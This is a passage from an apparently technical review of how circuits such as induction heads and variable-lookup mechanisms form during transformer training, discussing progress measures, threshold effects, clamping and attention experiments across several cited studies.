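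It is less clear why b was weak in the first place. It appeared in only one operand slot during training, which may have given the model fewer chances to learn to attend to it from the "=" token. But the description of the data excludes a from the same slot, and the paper reports no such problem with a.

The paper is also inconsistent about which cases with b were held out. Its description of the data and one of its sample sequences indicate that b never appeared in the first slot during training, but its analysis of the late improvement says the held-out cases had b in the second slot. The difference affects how to interpret the last phase. If the model never saw b in the second slot, it learned to generalize to a new position around step 15,000. If it did see b there, the last phase corrected an ordinary training error, after the model had failed for thousands of steps on a kind of problem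 in its training data.

### Why lookup can build on addition

The measures show that the model learned addition before lookup, but they don't explain why training would then connect the two. Exoo and colleagues addressed this with a theorem about a single step of gradient descent. Informally, if the model can already add and tags are already in place, one step on problems with one variable trains the second attention layer to match each variable's tag with itself.

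Consider v + m, where an earlier assignment gives the variable v the number n. At the start, the "=" token attends mainly to m, because m is a number in an operand slot. It gives only a little attention to every other position, including that of n. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The correct answer is n + m, and its logit in the idealised MLP is 2pq, where p is the attention to m and q is the attention to n. Increasing q raises this logit. More attention to filler tokens would not.
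2. The gradient therefore strengthens whatever connects the "=" token to n's position. The "=" token has v's tag and its own position vector. The assignment has v's tag, the number n and the position where it happens to occur.
3. The number and the position change from problem to problem, so over many problems their contributions are spread thinly across 59 numbers and many positions. But both ends always have the same tag. Its contribution is divided among only 12 variables, so it is stronger.
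4. The logits for m + m and n + n also depend on attention. These answers are correct only when m and n happen to be equal, and their effects on the gradient cancel out on average.

With a suitable step size, the main addition to the second layer's QK matrix is

Σ t_v (t_v + p₌)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the variables, t_v is the tag of variable v, and p₌ is the position vector of the "=" token. This is an associative memory like those in *Birth of a Transformer*. The product of t_v with itself links each tag to its own copy. The product with p₌ draws the "=" token to all assignments, whatever their variable. With tags of length one, the correct assignment gains 2 points in the QK score and any other assignment gains 1. The unwanted point does not change the ranking, and Exoo and colleagues expect further training on problems with several assignments to reduce it.

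By this argument, an addition module helps the model learn lookup because attending to n improves the answer when the MLP can already add n and m. If the MLP's output were still unrelated to the sum, attending to n would not consistently raise the right logit, and the gradient on that attention would have no clear direction.

The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The addition MLP and the first layer's attention are already in place and do not change.
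- The embeddings are all at right angles to one another, and so are the tags.
- Each problem has exactly one assignment and one variable in the sum, with variables, numbers and assignment positions chosen uniformly at random.
- The gradient is an average over all possible problems, and the model's logits start out so small that its predictions are nearly uniform.
- The vocabulary of numbers and the length of the sequence are both much larger than the number of variables.

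The experiment does not satisfy the last condition well. The proof treats terms on the order of V/N and V/T as small, where V is the number of variables, N is the number of numbers and T is the sequence length. With V = 12, N = 59 and T = 16, these ratios are 0.20 and 0.75. The terms might have little effect in practice, but the proof does not guarantee that.

A larger gap is that the theorem assumes the first layer has already given the "=" token the variable's tag. In the trained model just before the jump, "=" was still attending only to operands that were numbers, so it did not yet have the tag. It learned to collect the tag during the same 100 steps in which the second layer learned to match it. The theorem therefore explains only the second layer's part of the jump. The earlier proof by Bietti and colleagues covers first-layer attention, but it assumes that the matrices are trained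 one at a time, so it does not describe two layers changing together either.

The theorem also treats all variables alike, so it offers no explanation for the trouble with b.

### What changed in a second run

The detailed analysis comes from one training run. Exoo and colleagues repeated the training with the same settings and a different random start, and plotted the accuracy on each test set. Accuracy made the same two jumps, but at different times. This time the model learned k last instead of b, and the failures occurred when k was on the left side of the sum.

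The second run supports the broad sequence, since in both runs accuracy on ordinary problems with variables jumped before accuracy on held-out positions caught up. The step numbers and which variable was weak differed between the runs. The paper does not give the seven progress measures for the second run, so the evidence for the order of the individual components comes only from the first. However, Exoo and colleagues report that the attention patterns in the finished circuit were the same for all the random starts they examined.

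Initial weights can matter more than this on related tasks. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied simplified transformers that could solve a lookup task with any of several circuits. The initial weights determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the starting points that favoured each one. Exoo and colleagues designed their seven measures around the circuit they found, so if the variable-lookup task also allows several circuits, a run that learned a different one could score low on some of the measures and still answer correctly.

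## Do the parts of a circuit form in a fixed order?

In the variable-lookup model, the final MLP learned to add before the attention heads learned to fetch the right numbers. Circuits form in this order, from the output backwards, in some tasks but not others. In all of them, a part starts to improve once a change in it lowers the loss. The timing depends more on the other parts and on the training data than on the part's layer.

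### From the output backwards

Bietti and colleagues' network also learned its output matrix first, but their proof applies to matrices trained one at a time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that parts trained together form in a similar order.

Their sequences contain N item-label pairs and then one of the items again, like a longer "A 0 B 1 A". Items and labels are random vectors, and all the weights of the two-layer model start at zero. The data look the same after any rotation of the vectors, so training can change the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model is. In experiments, the weights grew much along only three of these, and a model restricted to those three learned almost the same way. These three directions match the three numbers in Reddy's equations: β for the first attention layer, α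 for the second and ξ for the output.

The order has much the same causes as in the network of Bietti and colleagues, but the equations also give the speed of each step. At the start of training, with many pairs, the three numbers grow as follows:

1. ξ grows at a rate of (1 − ξ)/N, because the correct label is a smaller part of what untrained attention returns when there are more pairs.
2. α grows at a rate of about ξ/(2N²). It depends on the faint trace of each item that untrained first-layer attention gives to its label, and this trace is itself only about 1/N as strong as it could be.
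3. β grows at about α times the rate of α, so it hardly moves at first.

Muşat and colleagues count a number as having emerged when it passes 1/2. They prove that ξ emerges first, after a time proportional to N, followed by α and then β, both after times proportional to N². For N = 100 pairs, their equations give about 70, 10,000 and 17,000 units of training time.

The proof of this order lets only the three numbers change. It also assumes that all the vectors are at right angles to each other and that the answer is always in the last pair.

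Edelman and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a similar tendency in their models, which went from making uniform predictions to counting single symbols and then pairs. They identified these stages by comparing the model's predictions with those of three fixed strategies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On a harder version of the task, where the next symbol depends on the previous two, the models went through four stages, the last of which was counting triples.

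The paper analyses a simplified model to see which layer learns first. The model has a matrix for the second layer and a list of weights for the first, one for each distance back it can attend. After one step of gradient descent with two symbols, the second layer favours matching a symbol with itself by about four to one. The first layer still gives most weight to the current token, and the previous token gets the largest weight only after the second step. A model whose first layer attends to the current token and whose second layer hasn't learned to match is effectively counting single symbols, which would explain the middle stage.

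For real transformers, Edelman and colleagues describe the evidence that the second layer learns first as "not so clear".

### A chain of lookups

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) reports the opposite order. The task is to follow a chain of pairs. Given the pairs D E, C D, B C and A B, and then the query A, the model must find B, use B to find C, and continue to E. Each sequence mixes four such chains and uses new random vectors as symbols.

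Muşat trained a 24-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. After working out the finished circuit by hand, he returned to the checkpoints, which he had saved every 10 epochs, and measured the average attention along each path of the circuit over 32 sequences. He took the moment when this average first passed 0.5 as the path's time of emergence:

| Layers | Symbol retrieved | Average attention passes 0.5 |
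|---|---|---|
| 14 and 21 | B | about epoch 450 |
| 22 | C | shortly afterwards |
| 23 | D | next |
| 24 | E | much later |

Layers 14 and 21 form an ordinary induction head. Each later head reuses the ones before it, so the circuit grows from its first lookup to its last. Muşat suggests that the head in layer 24 took longest because the existing circuit needed larger changes before that head could use it.

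The training targets made this order possible. The model had to output B, C, D and E, so each new head lowered the loss as soon as it worked. Muşat also trained 64 models that had to output only the last symbol of a three-step chain, and none learned the task. In that version, learning the first lookup did not lower the loss on its own.

Muşat proves that a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers. Four steps therefore need at least two layers, which leaves a 24-layer model room for many different circuits. Three 12-layer models trained on three-step chains learned different circuits. In all three, the first useful head linked the two symbols of each pair, but the later heads differed.

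### Three circuits in one training run

A model can also pass through several complete circuits, replacing one with the next. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, observed this in a setup they call in-context meta-learning. The setup has 64 items, 32 labels and three tasks, each of which randomly assigns a label to every item. A sequence has four item-label pairs from one task, followed by a query item. Because the query item isn't in any of the pairs, the model has to identify the task from the pairs and recall which label that task gives the query, rather than copy the answer.

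The main model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that chooses the label. Minegishi and colleagues computed three attention-pattern scores for each layer. Here A(i, j) is again the attention from position i to position j, and N is the number of pairs, so the query is at position 2N + 1:

| Score | Formula | What it measures | Value for even attention, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
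| Bigram | A(2N+1, 2N+1) | the query's attention to itself | 0.11 |
| Label attention | Σ A(2N+1, 2k), for k from 1 to N | the query's total attention to the labels | 0.44 |
| Chunk example | (1/N) × Σ A(2k, 2k−1), for k from 1 to N | each label's attention to its own item | 0.26 |

The accuracy rose in three jumps, and the scores changed at the same times:

| Circuit | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
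|---|---|---|---|
| Non-context | 30–40% | bigram | bigram |
| Semi-context | about 75% | label attention | bigram |
| Full-context | 100% | chunk example | label attention |

The first circuit does not use the pairs. The model has memorized the query's label under each of the three tasks and in effect picks one, which is right about a third of the time.

The second circuit uses the labels in the sequence but not the items they belong to. To explain why this helps, Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler version with two tasks, in which no two items share a label. The query then has two possible answers. If one of them appears among the four labels in the sequence, it belongs to another item, so the other answer must be correct. With K items, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), which gives a predicted accuracy of 1/2 + 2/(K − 1), or 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. The accuracy of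 models trained with only this circuit closely matched the prediction.

Elimination can't explain the 75% in the main experiment, because it would rarely apply with 64 items. Items there share labels at random, so a label may be common in one task and rare in another. The four labels together therefore give a clue to the task, which probably explains most of the gain.

In the third circuit, the first layer combines each label with its item, and the second layer reads the combined pairs. The model can now identify the task reliably.

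To test whether the circuits account for the plateaus, the researchers trained networks in which attention could follow only one circuit's pattern. Each network levelled off at the accuracy of the matching phase. The network restricted to the third pattern jumped straight to 100% accuracy, so the first two circuits are not necessary steps towards the third. But this network had an easier problem than the full model, because it didn't have to find the right pattern among others.

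### Smooth accuracy and sudden changes in attention

With two heads per layer, the jumps in accuracy largely disappeared. One head kept attending to the query in both layers, as in the first circuit, while the other ended up with the third circuit. With four heads, two behaved like the first head and two like the second.

Accuracy now rose gradually. At around step 30,000, the second head's bigram score in the second layer rose sharply while its label-attention score in the first layer was high. This pattern matches the semi-context circuit, which formed without a visible jump in accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues call it a hidden circuit.

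The other head probably makes the change harder to see in the model's accuracy. It can keep supplying memorized answers while the second head reorganizes, so the model doesn't depend on one circuit at a time. A smooth accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the parts are also changing smoothly.

### How the data change the order

Minegishi and colleagues removed phases by changing the data. With 32 items, the model skipped the first phase. With 128 or 256 items, it skipped the second, which would be expected if labels alone give less information about the task when more items share them. Adding noise to the items, which makes them harder to memorize, removed the second phase and, at the highest noise level, the first as well. When one task was much more common than the others, the model memorized that task first. On the rarer tasks, it went directly to the full-context circuit without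 memorizing, so the order varied between tasks within a single run.

Edelman and colleagues found that the middle stage, in which the model counts single symbols, was unnecessary and slowed learning. They trained a model on sequences in which counting single symbols does no better than guessing. It learned to count pairs much faster and without the long plateau, even when they tested it on the original kind of sequence.

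A partial solution can delay a better one because it uses up the loss that would have trained the better one. Musat and colleagues, in their 2026 work on inductive tasks, calculated the size of this effect for a two-layer model that can either memorize which token usually follows another or learn an induction head. Let r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorize. Let v be the share of the remaining queries in which the usual answer is wrong. Once memorization works, the gradient on the induction head shrinks to

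r + (1 − r) × v

of its earlier size. If both shares are 10%, this is 19%, so the induction head gets less than a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise have. Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long sequence multiplies the gradient by about b. The order in which the two mechanisms appear is thus partly a property of the dataset.

The effect of sequence length also depends on the task. In the 2025 theory, extra pairs delay the formation of the induction head because they are distractors. In in-context meta-learning, each extra pair is evidence about the task, and with 16 or more pairs the model quickly reached 100% accuracy in a single phase.

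Even for simple lookup, the delay isn't always quadratic in N. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found that the median learning time grew in proportion to N. In their task, each token contains both an item and its label, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. Not needing that head probably removes the second factor of N, which came from the faint trace in the untrained first layer.

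### How a threshold can reverse the order

To say that one part formed before another, researchers usually choose a threshold and record when each score passes it. Suppose two scores have these (invented) times:

| Threshold | Score A | Score B | First to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | step 1,000 | step 1,500 | A |
| 0.9 | step 5,000 | step 2,000 | B |

A starts earlier but takes longer to finish. If both scores rise in a straight line between these points, the order reverses at a threshold of about 0.56. Both orders are correct, since the first is based on when the parts become half-formed and the second on when they become nearly complete.

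The same reversal occurs in the theory of Muşat and colleagues. Their equations imply a fixed relation between the weights of the two attention layers:

α² = 2β + (e^β − 1)/(N − 1).

For 100 pairs, this gives:

| First-layer weight β | Second-layer weight α | Correct label's attention to its item | Query's attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
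| 3.0 | 2.5 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 5.3 | 3.5 | 50% | 3% |
| 7.0 | 5.0 | 85% | 26% |

If we measure weights, the second layer forms first with the proof's threshold of 1/2, but the first layer forms first with a threshold of 3. The first layer also forms first if we measure attention, because its attention has reached 50% when the second layer's is still at 3%. So a study that scores weight matrices and one that scores attention patterns could report opposite orders for the same run.

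In the second row, all three numbers have passed 1/2 and so have "emerged" in the proof's sense, but the query still attends to the correct label hardly more than to anything else. The theorem describes when the weights leave their starting point, well before the induction head works.

All-or-nothing measures such as recall create a similar gap. Recall counts a pair as stored once the correct position has the highest QK score, but among 256 positions, its attention weight doesn't pass 0.5 until its lead over the others reaches about 5.5. If the lead grows by 1 every 1,000 steps, the same matrix appears to form about 5,500 steps earlier by recall than by attention weight.

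Comparing a part with the whole model is also biased toward the part. If an answer takes four lookups and each succeeds independently 84% of the time, the model is right on only about half the problems. If the lookups and the model are both held to a 50% threshold, the lookups will always seem to come first, even if all four improve at the same rate.

### Phase boundaries, checkpoints and averages

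The boundaries between phases also depend on the rule used to place them. Minegishi and colleagues placed theirs where accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps. A rise from 40% to 75% spread evenly over 1,000 steps would meet this threshold, at 3.5 points per 100 steps, but the same rise over 2,000 steps would not. The plateaus are visible and the attention scores change at the same points, so their conclusion doesn't rest on the rule alone. On smoother curves, the number of phases would depend on the rule.

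Sparse checkpoints limit how precisely we can order events. In the invented example, checkpoints every 2,000 steps would show both scores passing 0.5 at step 2,000. Muşat drew straight lines between checkpoints to estimate when each path passed 0.5, but if attention jumps, the jump could have happened anywhere between two checkpoints. A difference of less than 10 epochs would therefore be weak evidence of which head came first.

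Getting more checkpoints from a finished training run requires training the model again. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia-14M, a small public language model, to study induction heads, saving the weights every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The new run used different hardware and a different data order, so it shows how such a model can develop, but not exactly how the original did.

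Smoothing can shift one curve relative to another. Suppose accuracy and an attention score both jump at step 2,000, and the researchers plot accuracy as an average over the previous 500 steps but leave the attention score unsmoothed. The accuracy curve will pass the halfway point of its jump at about step 2,250, so the attention score will appear to jump first. Averaging over runs can also hide sudden jumps, because if 100 runs each jump at a different time, their average rises gradually.

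A score can jump without a sudden change in what the model learns from its data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, even though the induction scores jumped. The researchers replaced the influential examples in the window where the heads emerged, steps 1,400 to 1,500, with influential examples from earlier or later in training. Replacements from either period worked better than random ones. The researchers concluded that induction heads form by steady accumulation until they reach a critical point.

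### Which orders recur across runs

The evidence on repetition is uneven:

| Order | How often researchers have seen it |
|---|---|
| Attention to labels in general, then the previous-token and induction patterns together (Reddy) | six runs, nearly identical |
| Addition before lookup (Exoo and colleagues) | two runs for accuracy, one for the separate components |
| Query only, then labels, then full pairs (Minegishi and colleagues) | accuracy plateaus in several runs, but other data can remove the first two |
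| Earlier steps of a chain before later ones (Muşat) | every run with intermediate targets for the loss, one run for the attention heads |
| Output, then second layer, then first layer (Muşat and colleagues) | proved for a simplified model, with a threshold of 1/2 |

Many of these orders describe what the whole model can do. Fewer studies have repeated their component scores over several runs. *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, by an independent researcher, is a small exception. It trained two-layer models on prompts such as "Mara amber; Ivo cedar; Sera linen; Q Ivo", where the answer is "cedar". There were three random starts for each of two schedules, one of which began with shorter prompts. The table gives the epoch at which accuracy first reached 90% and the best head's copying and routing scores first reached 0.85:

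| Run | Accuracy | Copying | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter prompts first, start 0 | 28 | 31 | 114 |
| Shorter prompts first, start 1 | 15 | 36 | 31 |
| Shorter prompts first, start 2 | 37 | 62 | never |
| Full prompts throughout, start 0 | 12 | 93 | 122 |
| Full prompts throughout, start 1 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Full prompts throughout, start 2 | 20 | 17 | 131 |

Five runs passed both the copying and routing thresholds. Copying passed first in four of them, and routing in the fifth. In three runs, accuracy reached 90% about 85 to 110 epochs before routing reached 0.85. The model can't retrieve an answer without some form of routing, so the 0.85 threshold must be stricter than the task requires. One run passed the copying threshold in the first epoch, long before it could do the task, so a head can evidently score well on copying before it has anything useful to copy.

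The researcher changed the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 and 0.90 and reports the same epochs for both scores. This is limited evidence that the choice of threshold doesn't matter, because each score also had to reach at least 0.75 on every type of test prompt. That requirement stayed fixed and may have determined many of the epochs. By epoch 114, the checkpoints were also about eight epochs apart, so the comparison could have missed small shifts.

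Much of the variation in timing may come from small differences at the start. Nguyen and Reddy derived an approximate learning time for their one-layer model when there are too many items to memorize:

time ≈ N × √(2π) × e^(−m),

where m is the initial strength with which the attention head matches a query to its earlier copy. A run that starts at m = −0.2 takes about 50% longer than one that starts at 0.2. They trained about 100 models for each sequence length and found the long tail of slow runs that the formula predicts.

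When the number of items to memorize is limited, whether a model learns to look up the answer can vary between runs. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 models with 9,666 items, close to the number at which memorizing and looking up are equally fast to learn. Some models learned to look up the answer fairly early and others never did, with few in between. An average learning time would describe almost none of these runs. Plotting each run separately would show both outcomes, and comparing the parts of the circuit within each run would show whether they form in the same order even when the timing differs.

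## Does a rising score mean that a component drives the learning?

Even if the previous-token score rises before the loss falls in every training run, we can't tell from timing alone whether the rise causes the fall. Both might result from a third change, such as growth in the matrix that copies labels.

Ablation at each checkpoint only partly solves the problem. If we remove a head at step 5,000 and accuracy falls, the model relies on that head at that step, but we still don't know whether training would have gone differently if the head had developed earlier or later. For this reason, Singh and colleagues call progress measures correlational, even those that use an ablation at every checkpoint. The same objection applies to the variable-lookup model, because Exoo and colleagues computed all seven of their measures on an ordinary training run. To test for a cause, researchers have to change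 a component during training and see how the rest of the network responds.

### Fixing part of a circuit throughout training

Singh and colleagues test whether a component drives the learning by using a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrite chosen activations with ideal values and let gradient descent train everything else. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control the activity of chosen neurons.

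Their network, the two-layer one that learned sequences like "A 0 B 1 A", has eight attention heads per layer and 64-dimensional vectors. A separate image network had already turned the 50 handwritten characters into vectors, and the different pairings of characters and labels gave 78,400 training sequences. The trained model also handled new characters and new pairs of labels, so it had learned a general circuit. For most of the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only one second-layer head, the one that becomes strongest in the full network.

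Singh and colleagues tried supplying a finished component by copying the first layer's weights from a trained network into a new one. The new network learned much faster when it had the same random starting weights as the trained one. A finished first layer writes its information along particular directions in the residual stream, and a second layer with different starting weights has to learn to read them. Copying weights therefore mixes the effect of having the finished component with the effect of having matching starting weights, so they fixed activations instead. For example, they gave a head perfect previous-token attention by setting its attention weight on the previous token to 1 and all its other attention weights to 0.

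### From five steps to three subcircuits

They divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies information about that token to the current position.
3. The second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right directions in the residual stream.
4. It matches the query with the key that contains the same item.
5. It copies the label it attends to into the output.

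Reading queries and keys in step 3 is part of matching, while reading values is part of copying the label. The researchers then fixed different combinations of steps and trained the rest:

| Fixed from the start | Still to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Previous-token attention | previous-token copying, matching, label copying | much the same |
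| Previous-token attention and copying | matching, label copying | plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Attention to the correct label | label copying | smooth decline |
| Label copying | previous-token attention and copying, matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| Previous-token attention and copying, label copying | matching | closer to a smooth decline |

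(The paper gives these lengths in iterations, but a whole run used about a million sequences in batches of 32, so the numbers must refer to sequences.)

The smooth declines are roughly exponential, so the loss falls fastest at the start, without an initial plateau, and then levels off. A plateau followed by a drop suggests that the steps still being learned depend on one another. Singh and colleagues held more and more steps fixed until the plateau disappeared. They identified three subcircuits this way: previous-token copying (steps 1 and 2), matching, and label copying. The evidence is clearest for label copying. For matching alone, they describe the curve only as "more exponential" than before.

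The first clamp matters most for progress measures because it made attention to the previous token, a standard progress measure, perfect from the first step. The plateau and the abrupt drop remained, so a rise in this score is not enough to end the plateau. Clamping other first-layer heads gave similar results, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with label copying.

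Earlier work focused on how the circuit finds the right token and often treated copying it as easy. The clamping results suggest that label copying also helps make the change abrupt.

### Three factors that have to grow together

A toy model shows how several smoothly learning parts can produce an abrupt change. Singh and colleagues use three vectors, but three numbers are enough to see the effect. Let the network learn a, b and c so that their product is 1, with the loss

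½ × (1 − abc)².

Gradient descent increases a at the rate (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If we fix b and c at 1, it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is 90 times as fast. Solving the equations for very small training steps gives these times:

| Fixed at 1 | Initial pull on a | Time until abc = 0.1 | Time until abc = 0.5 | Time until abc = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
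| nothing | 0.01 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| c | 0.10 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| b and c | 0.90 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

With nothing fixed, the product takes four-fifths of the time to reach 0.1 and the last fifth to go from 0.1 to 0.9. With b and c fixed, progress is fastest at the start. Fixing only c shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it, because a and b each still grow slowly while the other is small.

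If all three numbers start at exactly 0, they are at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. More parts make the plateau harder to leave, because a small step ε in all three numbers lowers the loss by about ε³, compared with ε² when there are only two.

We can also use the toy model to compare clamping with a progress measure. To score a at a checkpoint, we set b and c to 1 for the test and compute the loss, ½ × (1 − a)². This isolates a perfectly, but a has still come from the ordinary run:

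| Time | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The score improves slowly at first and then quickly because b and c controlled how fast a could grow at every earlier step. Setting them to 1 for the test doesn't undo their effect on a. So we can't infer from the abrupt curve whether a consists of several interacting parts.

### The same subcircuits measured in two ways

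Singh and colleagues made the same comparison in the real network. At each checkpoint of an ordinary training run, they tested label copying by giving the induction head perfect attention and measuring the loss. They tested the remaining steps together in the same way, using perfect previous-token attention. Both losses fell abruptly, but the label-copying loss fell earlier.

When they instead fixed the same attention patterns throughout training, label copying improved smoothly, while the other steps still improved abruptly. Only this clamping showed that the other steps contained interacting parts and label copying didn't.

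The checkpoint measures still described the ordinary run correctly. Label copying did improve abruptly in that run, because its progress depended on attention that was also still developing. The clamped curve helps to explain this abrupt improvement by showing how copying would improve with perfect attention from the start, which never occurs in ordinary training.

In another experiment, the researchers clamped one head's attention at different imperfect values, such as 70% on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. As they weakened the preference for the correct label, the loss curve gradually changed from a smooth decline to a plateau followed by a drop. Label copying can therefore begin to improve before attention is perfect.

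They then changed the data to see whether the subcircuits could explain delays in ordinary training:

| Change | Full circuit | Matching alone | Label copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | later drop | slower | about the same |
| More labels | later drop | about the same | much slower |

This is good evidence that the division is useful, because each change affected a different subcircuit. When the researchers fixed only the first layer and let matching and label copying develop together, both changes slowed learning, so they could not tell from that curve where the delay came from.

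The division into three subcircuits held for all five random starts. The effect of the data was slightly less consistent, because some ordinary runs learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

### Why removing a head can mislead

The strongest induction head can reach about 98% accuracy on its own, but removing it or any other single head hardly affects accuracy because the others compensate. Someone who only removed heads one at a time might conclude that none of them is important.

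The first layer is redundant too. Three of its heads attend to the previous token. When the researchers removed them one at a time, only one removal had a strong effect. Each head could support at least one of the strongest induction heads when they removed the other two.

These tests show what the heads can do after training, but a head can speed up learning even if the finished network doesn't need it. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times from the same random start, each time with a different second-layer head and no others in that layer. Every version learned the task, but later than the full network. The network learned almost as quickly with the fastest head and any one other as it did with all eight. The extra heads therefore helped during training, although removing one of them afterwards makes almost no difference.

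The fastest head in these tests was also the first to become an induction head in the full network. But the second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest when it learned alone. So we can't predict the order in which heads emerge in the full network just from how quickly each one learns alone.

### Attention during a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) combined a progress measure with changes made during training. Their main task is a moving-window sum. The model sees 16 numbers, each from 1 to 16. It must copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the sequence begins 3, 9, 12, the answer begins 3, 12, 4, because 3 + 9 = 12 and 9 + 12 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17.

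The model has one layer with one attention head, followed by an MLP. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so attention weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one. The attention progress measure is the share of the total attention that goes to the right positions:

APM = Σ |A(i, j)| over the pairs in Ω / Σ |A(i, j)| over all pairs.

Ω contains the pairs that a perfect solution needs. The first output needs one input position, and each later output needs two. If the sums cover only the rows that produce outputs, uniform attention gives a score of 31/392, or about 0.08.

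During training, the measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely fell. During this plateau, the model could already copy the first number, but it tended to repeat one token in the remaining positions. When this repetition peaked, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one.

To test whether attention affects the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights on the correct positions by a constant, from a chosen step until the end of training. Multiplying by 10 made the model learn faster, whether they started at the first step or at step 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 from the first step made it learn much more slowly.

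Attention to the right positions therefore affects how long the plateau lasts. But multiplying by 10 also gives the network much of the attention pattern it would otherwise have to learn. If attention starts out even, the score immediately rises from 0.08 to about 0.45. The experiments with smaller constants avoid this problem, but they make the correct connections weaker than the network's weights would otherwise produce, so some of the delay may be the time the network needs to compensate.

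Gopalani and Hu also fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final values and retrained the other parts. The plateau largely disappeared. It remained when they fixed only the final MLP, or only the embeddings and the output layer. They conclude that attention is a major bottleneck.

The comparison with the MLP may understate how much a finished MLP can help. The finished MLP was trained on input along the directions that the old attention layer used, and a new attention layer may have to learn to write along them. Singh and colleagues found this problem when they copied weights.

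In both the moving-window sum and the induction circuit, the plateau disappeared with correct attention from the output position to the information needed for the answer. Singh and colleagues tested this in the induction circuit by fixing the second layer's attention to the correct label. Perfect previous-token attention left the abrupt drop in place, but this doesn't contradict the moving-window result, because the previous-token head supplies only an early step in the induction circuit.

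### Supplying attention in other tasks

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same effect of attention on two other tasks. In one, the model sees 16 bits and must compute 16 new ones, each depending on three of the originals. In the other, it sees rows of coloured cells and must work out each new cell from the cell above and that cell's two neighbours. The researchers added a constant to the QK scores of the correct positions throughout training.

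On the first task, the model then learned smoothly and almost at once. On the second, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Without help, models made no progress in 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells. The right positions in both tasks are fixed in advance, whereas an induction head has to find its target from the content of the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues note that such heads may behave differently.

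They also tested attention without retraining. In the Pythia language models, they found the first checkpoint that could complete a given prompt and inserted its attention patterns into the checkpoint just before it. Patterns from up to 16 heads recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability, so better attention was nearly enough for the earlier checkpoint to succeed. The test doesn't show why the attention improved, and the researchers had selected the heads by their effect on the same prompt.

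### Changing a score through the training data

Another way to test a score is to change the training data to raise or lower it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed random strings of 20 tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into ordinary training text. Their models with 130 and 500 million parameters formed slightly more induction heads as a result, and formed them in earlier layers. Yet the higher induction activity brought no clear benefit when the models had to learn a task from examples in the prompt, where they did about as well as models trained only on ordinary text.

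At one billion parameters, the ordinary-text model did better on simple tasks, such as changing capitalization or choosing an item from a list. But it also had higher peaks in induction scores, so this result does not show that a model can have high scores without benefiting from them.

Sabry and Belz distinguish a mechanism that is merely visible from one that is "load-bearing", meaning that the model's performance depends on it. They removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the change in performance on the simple tasks, relative to the intact model:

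| Parameters | Training text | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | ordinary | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 130 million | with copied strings | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 500 million | with copied strings | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | with copied strings | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that ordinary text makes models rely more on a few induction heads. The raw drops support this at every size, but removing random heads gave a 17% improvement, which suggests a lot of noise. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the comparison reverses at 500 million parameters, where the extra drop is 10.4 points for ordinary text and 14.1 with copied strings. The experiment is better evidence that induction scores can rise without improving performance than it is about which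 training text makes the heads more important.

The model that Şahin and colleagues trained without rewarding copying had fewer and weaker induction heads than the normal model. On tests where the examples in the prompt did not contain the correct answer, it still began to improve at about the same time as the normal model, and by the end of training it scored higher (22.1% versus 15.1%). The sudden growth of induction heads therefore doesn't seem necessary for this ability.

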